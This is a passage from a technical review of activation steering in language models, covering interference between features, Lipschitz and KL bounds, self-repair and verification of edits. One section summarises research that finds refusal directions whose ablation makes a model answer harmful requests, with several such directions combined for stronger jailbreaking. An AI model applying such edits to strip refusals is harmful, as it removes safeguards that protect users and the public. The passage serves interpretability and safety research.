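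The longer and shorter activations point the same way, so the next component writes the same output for both. The difference comes from adding that output to a longer or shorter stream. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little capacity for other information, which is consistent with the formula above. For an activation that starts perpendicular to s, the other features keep 71% of their strength in the stream at the original length and 86% at 1.2 times that length, so what later layers add is less likely to outweigh them.

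### Attention

An attention head gives each available token a score, the inner product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from that token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

Suppose an attention head scores token A at 1 and token B at 2, which gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A's value adds 4 along the refusal direction and B's adds nothing, so the head writes 1.08 along refusal. If the head matches formality in the query with something in A's key, steering the current token towards formality by 2 might raise A's score to 3 and leave B's at 2. The weights then swap, and the head writes 2.92. The refusal reading rises by about 1.85, although formality and refusal are orthogonal and the edit didn't touch A or B.

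Normalisation adds another source of interference. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, consider activations that are sums of parts, such as one for a token's position and one for its type. Some heads need only one of these parts. A head that attends to the previous token, for example, needs only position. But because normalisation comes before the head's linear maps, the head receives

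x_position / ‖x_position + x_type‖

up to a constant. If the position part has length 2 and an orthogonal type part has length 1, the normalised position part has length 0.89. If the type part has length 4, it has length 0.45. Information about type therefore affects a head that reads only position.

The interference disappears only if the total length is the same for every combination of parts. Menary and colleagues prove that this requires each part to have a fixed length and to be orthogonal to the others, a structure they call orthogonal spheres. Even if a model has learned this structure, ablation breaks it, because setting one part's length to zero changes the shared denominator. Replacing the part with another point on its sphere would leave the denominator unchanged.

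Small changes of scale can have large effects on heads that put nearly all their weight on one token. Rescaling the query multiplies every score by the same factor and keeps their order, but rescaling a single key can change it. With scores of 100 and 95, the first token gets 99.3% of the weight. If an edit removes a tenth of the squared length of the second token's activation but nothing that the head reads, normalisation raises that token's score to 100.1, and it gets 53%. Menary and colleagues call this kind of switch "circuit collapse".

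The sensitivity tests used small transformers trained on addition problems. For 90% of the attention, the lengths of the attended activations were within 20% of the median, roughly as the theory predicts. Random noise in the lengths of queries and keys caused 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns to collapse at a noise level of 11%, or at 5.5% and 7.5% in two variants of the model. Adding 1% noise to queries, keys and messages in every layer lowered accuracy by about 10%, mostly through heads with spread-out attention.

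These experiments show how much damage interference of a given size would do, but not how much interference occurs. Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe interference directly. They also trained a model that normalises queries, keys and values after the linear maps, so that the subspaces need only be linearly independent. This model did about as well on familiar problems but worse on more complex ones (47% accuracy instead of 67%), so removing the constraint may have drawbacks.

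There don't seem to be any later direct tests of the theory in large language models, but Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements give some indirect evidence. In Llama and Qwen models, the lengths of activations at the last prompt token vary relatively little from the middle layers onwards, which fits the theory, but they vary much more in Gemma models. These are lengths of whole activations, so they can't show whether the individual parts have fixed lengths.

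### Gating

In the MLPs of many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, each unit multiplies two readings of its input x:

s(⟨a, x⟩) × ⟨b, x⟩, where s(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

The first factor is called the gate. Suppose that a is the formality direction, b is the agreement direction, and the unit writes its result along the refusal direction. Without normalisation, the unit writes 1.46 when formality is 1 and agreement is 2. Steering formality to 3 raises this to 5.72, and ablating formality reduces it to 0, even if all three directions are orthogonal.

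The side effect is proportional to agreement, so it changes sign when agreement does. Testing the edit only on prompts with zero agreement would show no damage. Averaging over prompts with positive and negative agreement might also show none, because the effects can cancel even if the edit changes refusal on every prompt.

An edit can't avoid every such unit, just as it can't avoid every feature in superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units per layer reading from 4,096 dimensions, so their a and b vectors span the space unless the weights are arranged very unusually. Any guarantee has to come from bounding the size of what the units write.

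### Representational independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured how two orthogonal directions affect each other across layers. One was v, the usual difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They found the other, r, by gradient descent, with three objectives:

- Ablating r should make the model answer harmful requests.
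- Adding r should make it refuse harmless ones.
- Ablating r on harmless prompts should change the next-token probabilities as little as possible.

They kept r orthogonal to v, ablated one of the two directions throughout the model, and measured the cosine between the other direction and the activation at the last token of 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction made the other less strongly expressed in later layers. The shortening of the activation by ablation can't alone explain this decrease, because it makes cosines with orthogonal directions larger in magnitude.

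Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

cos(h, λ) = cos(h_μ, λ) and cos(h, μ) = cos(h_λ, μ)

where h is the normal activation and h_μ is the activation in a run that ablates μ at each layer. To search for such directions, they add a term to the objectives for r, namely the squared differences between these cosines for r and v, averaged over layers.

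In Gemma 2 2B, this search found a direction that still controlled refusal and was nearly independent of v, in that ablating either one barely affected the other. Repeating the search gave more directions, each nearly independent of all the earlier ones, though later ones were less effective at jailbreaking the model. Ablating several at once worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating v. This supports the claim that the directions affect different mechanisms.

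The search makes the differences small at the last token of the harmful prompts used for training, but this doesn't prove independence. The differences could be larger at other tokens or on other kinds of prompt, and ablating r could still affect a feature that the search didn't include.

Exact independence is almost impossible under this definition. If λ and μ are orthogonal, ablating μ at the first edited layer already multiplies the cosine with λ by 1/√(1 − ρ). The cosine stays the same only if the reading on λ or μ is zero. A usable guarantee would need a stated tolerance and a bound on how often new prompts exceed it.

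Selectivity can also depend on the layer. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two directions in Gemma-2-9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The two directions had an overlap of 0.25 at layer 20. Ablating sparse-autoencoder features aligned with the harmful-request direction at that layer lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusal of questions about the model stayed at 100%.

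At layer 31, the corresponding edit also increased the model's compliance with questions about itself by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. With only 10 to 20 prompts per category, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 1.35. Still, the result suggests that editing at a later layer doesn't necessarily reduce side effects, even though fewer layers remain to spread them.

### Orthogonalised steering vectors

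Another way to limit interference is to make the steering vectors orthogonal to each other. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*) tried this with vectors for the Big Five personality traits. Their strictest method, symmetric orthogonalisation, treats all the vectors alike and removes every overlap between them. They steered each trait up and down, had another model score the resulting text from 1 to 5, and took the difference between the two scores. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

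| Steered trait | Effect on it, before → after | Largest effect on another trait, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | −3.5 → −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | −2.9 → 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | −3.1 → −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 → −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | −3.1 → −3.1 |

Orthogonalisation reduced the largest side effect by only 7% on average, leaving it about as large as the intended effect. In an 8B Mistral model, it fell by 15% on average. The text was also less fluent than in the group's earlier work with ordinary vectors.

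Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits are coupled inside the models. But some interference would remain even if everything after the edit were linear, because making the vectors orthogonal to each other doesn't make them orthogonal to the traits' original directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), whose method they build on, reports an overlap of −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. For two vectors with overlap o, symmetric orthogonalisation leaves each new vector with an overlap of

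(√(1 + o) − √(1 − o)) / 2

with the other original direction. Here that is −0.29, so about half of the interference survives. Making the agreeableness vector perpendicular to the original neuroticism direction would remove all of this linear interference.

The scores might also move together for reasons outside the model. A judge may rate a warm and curious reply as both more agreeable and less neurotic, regardless of how the steering worked.

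Interference between traits isn't always this strong. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the score for carelessness, a correlated trait, by 15.4. *ORBIT* (2026) finds that the overlap between the same two steering vectors can range from nearly zero to strongly negative across layers. The choice of layer therefore determines which traits interfere, and picking one where the vectors happen to be orthogonal isn't a dependable solution.

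### Inactive pathways

An edit can also produce the intended output through a part of the model that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this for patching, which copies the component along a direction from one prompt's activation into another's. Its toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, so the output is x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it were not always 0.

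Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 uses variation in the first value to activate the second. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the input, is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off as John is giving something to someone, so the model should predict "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP's hidden units so that patching it would make the model prefer "John". The patch closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' logits. Patching the whole MLP widened the gap by 8%, so the MLP didn't normally carry this information in a way that affected the answer. Most of the MLP's 3,072 hidden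 dimensions can't affect its output, because the output has only 768. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the patch closed only 13.5% of the gap.

An activation edit that changes the target behaviour therefore hasn't necessarily changed the model's own representation of the target. The normally inactive pathway may also have side effects that never appear in ordinary activations. In the toy network, a covariance matrix estimated from unedited runs would give the second hidden value zero variance, even though that value has the largest effect on the output.

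Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test of removing the ineffective part also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third value is the obvious place to patch. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the ineffective part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

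That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length gives an output of 5. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes the test as well, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in the toy network.

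Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage change in the logit gap can correspond to a very small change in probability. For example, the gap halves if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so a single one that closes nearly half of the gap matters. The average gap in their data was about 3.5, so the change wasn't trivial. Neither objection explains why patching one direction had more effect than patching the whole MLP.

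Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one movie-review example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the entire final activation moved the log odds between two answers by exactly as much as replacing the input. Patching one trained direction moved them three times as far. To first order, the other directions would have moved them back by twice the effect of replacing the input.

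The training objective caused most of this excess. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training on it favours directions whose influence the rest of the activation normally cancels. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Trained directions sometimes had an effect at places in the network where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess there came through changes in later attention weights, as in the example where steering formality changed which token a head attended to.

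## Worst-case bounds carried through many layers

Multiplying the maximum factors by which each component can magnify a difference between two inputs gives a worst-case bound on an edit's effect. This doesn't require tracing the edit through every attention head and gated unit, which nobody can do for a large model.

Let δ be the difference between the edited and unedited activations just before an attention or MLP branch φ. If φ has the Lipschitz bound L, the branch's two outputs differ by at most L‖δ‖. The stream also still carries δ itself, so after the branch the difference is at most

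‖δ‖ + L‖δ‖ = (1 + L)‖δ‖

After k such branches, the bound is (1 + L)ᵏ times the length of the edit. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and therefore 64 branches. If L is 1 for every branch, an edit could grow by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. If L is 0.1, the factor is about 450. An edit made halfway through passes through only 32 branches, which lowers these factors to about 4 × 10⁹ and 21. To keep the factor for all 64 branches below 10, L would have to be below 0.037.

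Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, also derive a bound that adds up the contributions of every path through the network. At each branch, a path either goes through it, which multiplies the path's contribution by L, or skips it. With 64 branches and L = 0.1, the path that skips every branch contributes 1, the 64 paths through exactly one branch contribute 6.4 in total, and the 2,016 paths through exactly two contribute 20.2. Luo and colleagues describe the product form as significantly tighter than the sum over paths, but for a chain of residual branches the two are equal, because expanding (1 + L)⁶⁴ gives one term per path.

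For a simple MLP, L is at most the product of the spectral norms of its two matrices and the steepest slope of its activation function, which is 1 for ReLU and about 1.13 for GELU. This bound can be far too large. If the first matrix doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the second matrix does the same with the coordinates swapped, the product of the norms is 4, but together the matrices shrink every vector to a fifth of its length. The gated MLPs in Llama and Qwen have no global bound, because they multiply two readings of the input, and the result can grow with the square of the input, so its slope has no upper limit.

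### Bounds for attention

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no global bound either. Suppose that in one head each token is a single number, the score is the product of two tokens, and the value is the token itself. Let the tokens be 0, R and −R. The first token's score with every token is 0, so all three get equal weight and its output is their average, 0. Raising the first token slightly shifts weight towards R. The output then changes at a rate equal to the variance of the three numbers, 2R²/3, plus 1/3 because the token's own value also changes. This rate is 67 when R is 10 and 6,667 when R is 100, so no fixed K can cover every R.

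A bound exists if the inputs have limited length. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that all known bounds for attention need this restriction, and consider it harmless in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. That argument doesn't cover activation editing, since an edited activation may match no possible input. Normalisation fills this gap by limiting the length of all activations, edited or not, before they reach the head. However, it magnifies small changes by up to √d/‖h‖, so a complete bound also needs a minimum length for h.

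For n tokens of length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that a head in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. The bound grows with √n because it treats the whole sequence as one long vector. If all n tokens attend only to the edited token and V leaves vectors unchanged, each of the n outputs moves by the full edit, so the long vector moves by √n times the size of the edit. Castin and colleagues also prove that the worst case grows this fast at realistic sequence lengths.

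Their estimates for BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖R² is at least in the hundreds for typical heads. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 1,000 tokens, the bound for one head is about 5,500. Thirty-two attention branches with that bound would multiply an edit by up to 10¹²⁰, even without counting the MLPs or normalisation. A second bound grows exponentially with ‖A‖R² but doesn't depend on the number of tokens. If ‖A‖R² were 1, the second bound would be about 30, which is tighter than the first for any prompt longer than 145 tokens. With ‖A‖R² = 100, the second bound is about 10⁸⁹.

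On real text, attention is less sensitive than this. Castin and colleagues measured its local sensitivity on passages of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a passage 16 times as long was about twice as sensitive, compared with four times under √n growth. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger normalised activations.

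Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a tighter local bound from the attention weights. If the two largest weights are p₁ and p₂, the local sensitivity of the softmax is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), which never exceeds ½. In a large vision transformer, this estimate was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier one. For the head described earlier, which puts 99.3% of its weight on one token, the formula gives 0.014, so tiny changes in the scores barely change the weights. Yet a moderate edit to the other token reduced that 99.3% to 47%, so the bound covers a large edit only if it holds at every point between the original and edited states.

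Kim and colleagues propose replacing the inner product in the attention score with the negative squared distance between query and key. If queries and keys use the same matrix, the head has a global bound, which is about 74 times a product of weight norms for 1,000 tokens and heads of width 64. But this only helps models built with the new kind of attention.

### Training a model with a small bound

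Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build the guarantee into the model. They changed a 145-million-parameter transformer in several ways:

- Each residual step computes ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)φ(x), where N is the number of layers. If φ has a bound of 1, so does the whole step, whereas x + φ(x) would have a bound of 2.
- Attention divides its scores by the width of the head instead of by the square root of the width, and multiplies its output by a third.
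- The MLPs use GELU divided by its steepest slope, 1.1289.
- There are no normalisation layers.
- After every training step, the training procedure limits the norm of each weight matrix to a maximum, σ.

The calculation of the overall bound starts with how long the activations could become at each layer, since the attention bound depends on this. The bounds for the branches are then combined layer by layer. Lengths are root-mean-square (RMS) values, taken at the token where the value is largest.

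| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| σ = 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| σ = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was right about half as often as the baseline. The last model matched the baseline but needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless for limiting the effects of an edit. Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows rapidly with depth unless the weights have norms of at most 1.

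Even the bound of 10 depends on how the model scales its logits. The model multiplies its final logits by 8, so the layers before that contribute a factor of only about 1.25. Removing the multiplication would lower the bound to about 1.25 and make the probabilities more even, without changing which token is most probable. A Lipschitz bound on logits therefore means little unless one knows how large the logits are.

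The paper's description of the calculation also wrongly divides each MLP's bound by 1.1289, although the rescaled GELU already has a maximum slope of 1. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 to about 11 and make no practical difference to the 10²⁶⁴.

Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations, measured on a batch of 393,000 tokens, as a sign that the last model operates far from its worst case. This is probably right, but small outputs don't imply low sensitivity. The function sin(1,000,000x) stays between −1 and 1, yet its slope reaches a million. If edited activations stay within 160, as the measured ones did, no entry can change by more than 320. That is far below what a factor of 10²⁶⁴ would allow, but it rests on one batch and wouldn't exclude serious damage.

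Smaller models did better. A three-layer transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare, where each token is a single character. It had a lower loss than a larger standard model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the standard model may not have been well tuned. They also trained two image classifiers with the same 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The one with the lower bound was more robust to adversarial changes to the image. However, there is no known way to keep the bound low in a language model of useful quality.

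### From logits to generated text

Suppose that some argument does establish that an edit changes no logit by more than ε. Let pᵢ be the original probability of token i and Δᵢ the change in its logit. Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = ln(Σpᵢ exp(Δᵢ)) − Σpᵢ Δᵢ

By a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma, this expression is at most w²/8 if all the Δᵢ lie in an interval of width w. Here they lie between −ε and ε, so w = 2ε and

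KL ≤ ε²/2

This bound is nearly exact in the worst case. If two tokens each have a probability of one half and their logits move by 0.1 in opposite directions, the divergence is 0.00499 and the bound is 0.005. The bound is looser when the probabilities are less balanced. If the model assigns 99% probability to one token, the largest possible divergence is only about 4% of the bound for small ε.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the bound depends only on the width w. In the invented model from the first section, steering raised one logit by 3 and left the other unchanged, so w is 3 and the bound is 9/8, or 1.125. The actual divergence was 0.83.

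For a text of T tokens, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts that the unedited model would write. This total is at most Tε²/2 if the limit on the logits holds at every step, including the effects of edits to earlier tokens. With ε = 0.1 and T = 500, the bound is 2.5 nats (units of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms).

A divergence of 2.5 nats is too large to guarantee similar text. The probability of a refusal could fall from 90% to about 4%, or a behaviour that used to occur once in 1,000 responses could occur in 92% of them. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2), which here is at most ε√T/2. With ε = 0.1, this limit reaches 1 at 400 tokens and becomes vacuous. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points over 500 tokens, ε would have to be below 0.009.

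Combining this with the bound on the layers shows that the edits the theory can cover are far smaller than actual edits. Suppose an edit can grow by a factor of 450, each logit is the inner product of the final activation with a vector of length 1, and there is no final normalisation. To guarantee that no logit changes by more than 0.1, the edit could be at most 0.0002 long. If the activation has a length of 100, the instruction-following edits that Cai and colleagues selected would be 50 to 150 long.

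The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 has another problem. Its bound limits the RMS change over all the logits, not the largest change in any single logit. If the RMS change is 0.1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, one logit could still move by 22.

### Cancellation and self-repair

The main weakness of norm bounds is that they ignore direction. Suppose each of 64 branches has an L of exactly 0.1. If every branch adds a tenth of the incoming difference, the difference grows by a factor of 450. If every branch subtracts a tenth, the difference shrinks to 0.1% of its original length. If every branch adds a change perpendicular to the difference, the difference grows by only 37%. All three networks have the same norms, so any bound that uses only norms has to allow for growth by a factor of 450.

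Trained models do seem to have some branches that subtract. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Late MLPs also tended to lower the probability of the token that was currently most likely, so they would lower it less if an ablation had already weakened that token. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

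*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the same effect for individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 2 to a token's logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.8, the rest of the model has repaired 60% of the loss. Many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair, across models of different sizes and families. To avoid measuring noise, the paper averages over only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, so the results don't describe repair on typical tokens.

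Some of this repair happens without later layers. In Pythia-1B, it also occurred for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them. The final normalisation can still make up part of the loss by rescaling what is left.

A change can also appear damped simply because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, which makes the change relatively smaller even if nothing removes it. For example, a perpendicular change of length 10 turns an activation of length 20 by 27 degrees. If the activation later grows to 200 and the change stays the same, the angle is only 3 degrees. The dense models in the first section that almost completely undid a 102-degree rotation may have actively corrected it, or the change may have become smaller relative to their growing activations.

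Self-repair can also undo an edit's intended effect as easily as its side effects, and the compensating layers must change their outputs, which may disturb other features. The ablation experiments removed whole heads or layers, so their results may not carry over to adding a steering vector.

To turn cancellation into a guarantee, one would need to prove that the branches oppose differences. Let c be the change in a branch's output caused by δ, and suppose that its length is at most L‖δ‖ and that ⟨δ, c⟩ is at most −m‖δ‖². Then

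‖δ + c‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2⟨δ, c⟩ + ‖c‖² ≤ (1 − 2m + L²)‖δ‖²

With L = 0.1 and m = 0.05, each branch multiplies the squared length of the difference by at most 0.91. Over 64 branches, the difference would shrink to at most 5% of its original length, whereas the bound based on L alone allows it to grow 450-fold. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition, and a branch that reads a feature and writes more of it would violate the condition.

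Layers can be designed never to enlarge differences between inputs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses layers that take the form of gradient descent steps. A small enough gradient step on a smooth convex function never moves two points further apart, so such a layer can have a Lipschitz bound of 1 despite its residual connection. The paper's MLP layers have this property for all inputs, but its attention layers have it only for inputs in a bounded region, and the permitted step size depends on that region. Even then, the bound of 1 applies only to changes in one token with its context fixed. Changes to the context have a separate constant, which depends on the depth and can be larger.

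### Formal verification

Formal verification can account for some cancellation in existing models because it tracks how quantities depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a branch subtracts x/2. A program that tracks only ranges treats x and x/2 as unrelated, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the result. If it keeps the formula x − x/2, it finds the correct range of −0.5 to 0.5.

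Nonlinear components make it harder to keep worst-case bounds tight. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 3, a common approach is to replace the function with the region between it and the line 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, the region includes values up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. This slack passes to the next layer, which adds its own. A program can avoid the slack by treating z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, but each additional unit can double the number of cases.

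If we know the range of each attention score, we can compute the exact range of a head's output. Raising a token's score increases the output if the token's value is above the current average and lowers it otherwise, so the extremes occur when every score is at one end of its range. In the earlier example, tokens A and B have scores of 1 and 2, and their values add 4 and 0 along the refusal direction. If each score can move by 0.5 either way, the head writes between 0.48 and 2.00 along refusal. A bound based only on softmax's Lipschitz constant of ½ gives a wider range, 0.08 to 2.08. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses exact optimisation of the softmax to tighten transformer verification. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) propose other verification methods.

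Scale remains the main obstacle. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the two main approaches, abstract interpretation and SMT solving, still work only for small networks. Abstract interpretation passes sets of possible values through the network, as in the examples above, while SMT solvers search for a counterexample or prove that none exists. The review's forecast is that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Existing certificates for transformers also mostly cover small changes to input embeddings or synonym substitutions, whereas a steering edit can be as large in norm as the activation itself.

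Running the model on a known prompt with a known edit gives the exact next-token probabilities, so no certificate is needed. If the prompt and direction are fixed and only the strength varies, the possible activations at an edited token form a line segment, a far smaller set than a ball in 4,096 dimensions. Verifying a range of strengths might therefore be possible in larger models than verifying robustness to arbitrary changes, although each certificate would cover only one prompt.

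## Local bounds from derivatives

The Jacobian of all the layers after an edit, taken together, accounts for the cancellation between branches that worst-case bounds ignore. It describes the effect of only very small edits, so a guarantee for a larger edit also needs a limit on how much the Jacobian changes between the original and edited activations.

Let g(α) be some output, such as a logit, after adding αv to an activation. If g is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

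g(α) = g(0) + αg′(0) + ½α²g″(ξ)

for some ξ between 0 and α. The last term is the remainder. Dropping it gives an estimate. A bound requires a number M that g″ never exceeds in size between 0 and α, which puts the estimate within ½Mα² of the truth. Unlike a global Lipschitz constant, M only has to hold on the path from the unedited activation to the edited one.

For example, the gated unit from the section on gating writes 1.46 when formality is 1 and agreement is 2. Its slope with respect to formality is 1.86 at that point, so the estimated effect of raising formality by 2 is 3.71. The second derivative is at most 0.605 in size over that range, so the remainder is at most 1.21 in size and the true change, which is 4.25, must lie between 2.50 and 4.92. Refining the estimate with the second derivative at the starting point gives 4.92, which is further from the true change than 3.71 is.

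Finding M for a whole language model is hard for the same reasons that formal verification is, so most methods drop the remainder or estimate its size from samples.

### The second-order cost of an edit

The KL divergence is zero without an edit and never negative, so its first derivative is zero at that point and its leading term is quadratic. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use this term as the cost of an edit δh. It comes from three steps:

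1. Expanding the exact formula from the previous section, ln(Σpᵢ exp(Δᵢ)) − ΣpᵢΔᵢ, to second order in the logit changes Δᵢ leaves half their variance, weighted by the original probabilities.
2. Each logit is the inner product of a token's vector wᵢ with the final activation. If the final activation changes by x, the variance is xᵀHx, where H is the covariance matrix of the wᵢ under the same probabilities.
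3. To first order, the edit changes the final activation by x = J δh, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between.

The result is

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀJᵀHJ δh

Both the softmax and the layers can make this estimate wrong. In the invented model from the first section, steering raised one of two logits by 3. Step 1 estimates the resulting divergence as 0.47, but it is actually 0.83. Step 3 gives a worse estimate, zero, because the Jacobian doesn't capture the effect of the inactive feed-forward unit.

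### The cheapest direction

Write G for JᵀHJ. Wang and colleagues look for the edit that changes a target concept by a set amount ρ at the lowest cost. If β is a probe for the concept at the final layer, its reading rises fastest at the edited layer along q = Jᵀβ, and the requirement is ⟨q, δh⟩ = ρ. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost must be a multiple of q, so Gδh = νq for some number ν. Solving for ν gives

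δh = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

at a cost of ρ²/(2qᵀG⁻¹q). When G has no inverse, the formula uses a generalised one, and in practice Wang and colleagues add a multiple of the identity to G.

Suppose G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. The optimal edit is (0.2, 0.8), with an objective value of 0.4. Moving along q gives (0.5, 0.5), with a value of 0.625. COAST minimises a similar quadratic objective, but its matrix comes from the covariance of activations, whereas G measures how strongly each direction affects the model's predictions.

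### From total to off-target divergence

The quantity being minimised includes the intended change, so minimising it doesn't necessarily minimise the off-target change. Wang and colleagues prove a connection between the two for separable concepts. A concept that distinguishes pairs of tokens such as "run" and "runs" is separable if the odds of the second form against the first are the same for every verb. For example, probabilities of 0.3 for "run" and 0.1 for "runs", and 0.15 for "walk" and 0.05 for "walks", meet this condition because the odds are 1 to 3 for both verbs.

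The total divergence then splits into a part for the choice of verb form and a part for everything else. Fixing the concept change fixes the first part, so the edit that minimises the total divergence also minimises the second part.

That second part is still broader than off-target KL, which Wang and colleagues compute only over tokens outside the verb pairs. If the pairs have a total probability of m₀ before the edit, the second part is the sum of

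- the divergence in how much probability the pairs receive in total,
- m₀ times the divergence in how the pairs share it, and
- (1 − m₀) times the off-target KL.

Wang and colleagues argue that the last term dominates when m₀ is small, and they say this holds in their tests. But they accept a context only if the three most probable next tokens all belong to the pairs and have a combined probability of at least 0.7, so the weight on off-target KL is at most 0.3. At a weight of 0.3, an edit with an off-target KL of 0.10 and a combined 0.01 from the other two terms has a total of 0.04. An edit with half the off-target KL but 0.04 from the other terms has a total of 0.055, so the first edit would be chosen over it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the chosen edit minimises off-target KL in these contexts.

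Separability must also hold after the edit. If an edit raises the log odds by t for one verb and 2t for another, odds that were equal before the edit are no longer equal.

### FishBack in practice

Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". For each form and layer, they used 50 contexts from web text on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 on Qwen3-8B. With each method, they tried to bring the new form's share of the probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They compared off-target KL only when both methods reached the same target in the same context.

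The table compares FishBack with five other methods. CAA averages activation differences over many pairs of examples, ActAdd uses one pair of prompts, ITI uses trained probes, ReFT trains the edit itself, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. For each method, the table gives the median ratio of its off-target KL to FishBack's, followed by the share of cases that FishBack won. For the two 8B models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

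| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (68.7%) | 2.22 (69.0%) | 1.77 (71.3%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (93.9%) | 3.50 (84.5%) | 2.93 (85.0%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80.1%) | 3.08 (77.9%) | 3.61 (87.6%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87.2%) | 2.20 (71.1%) | 1.93 (70.3%) |
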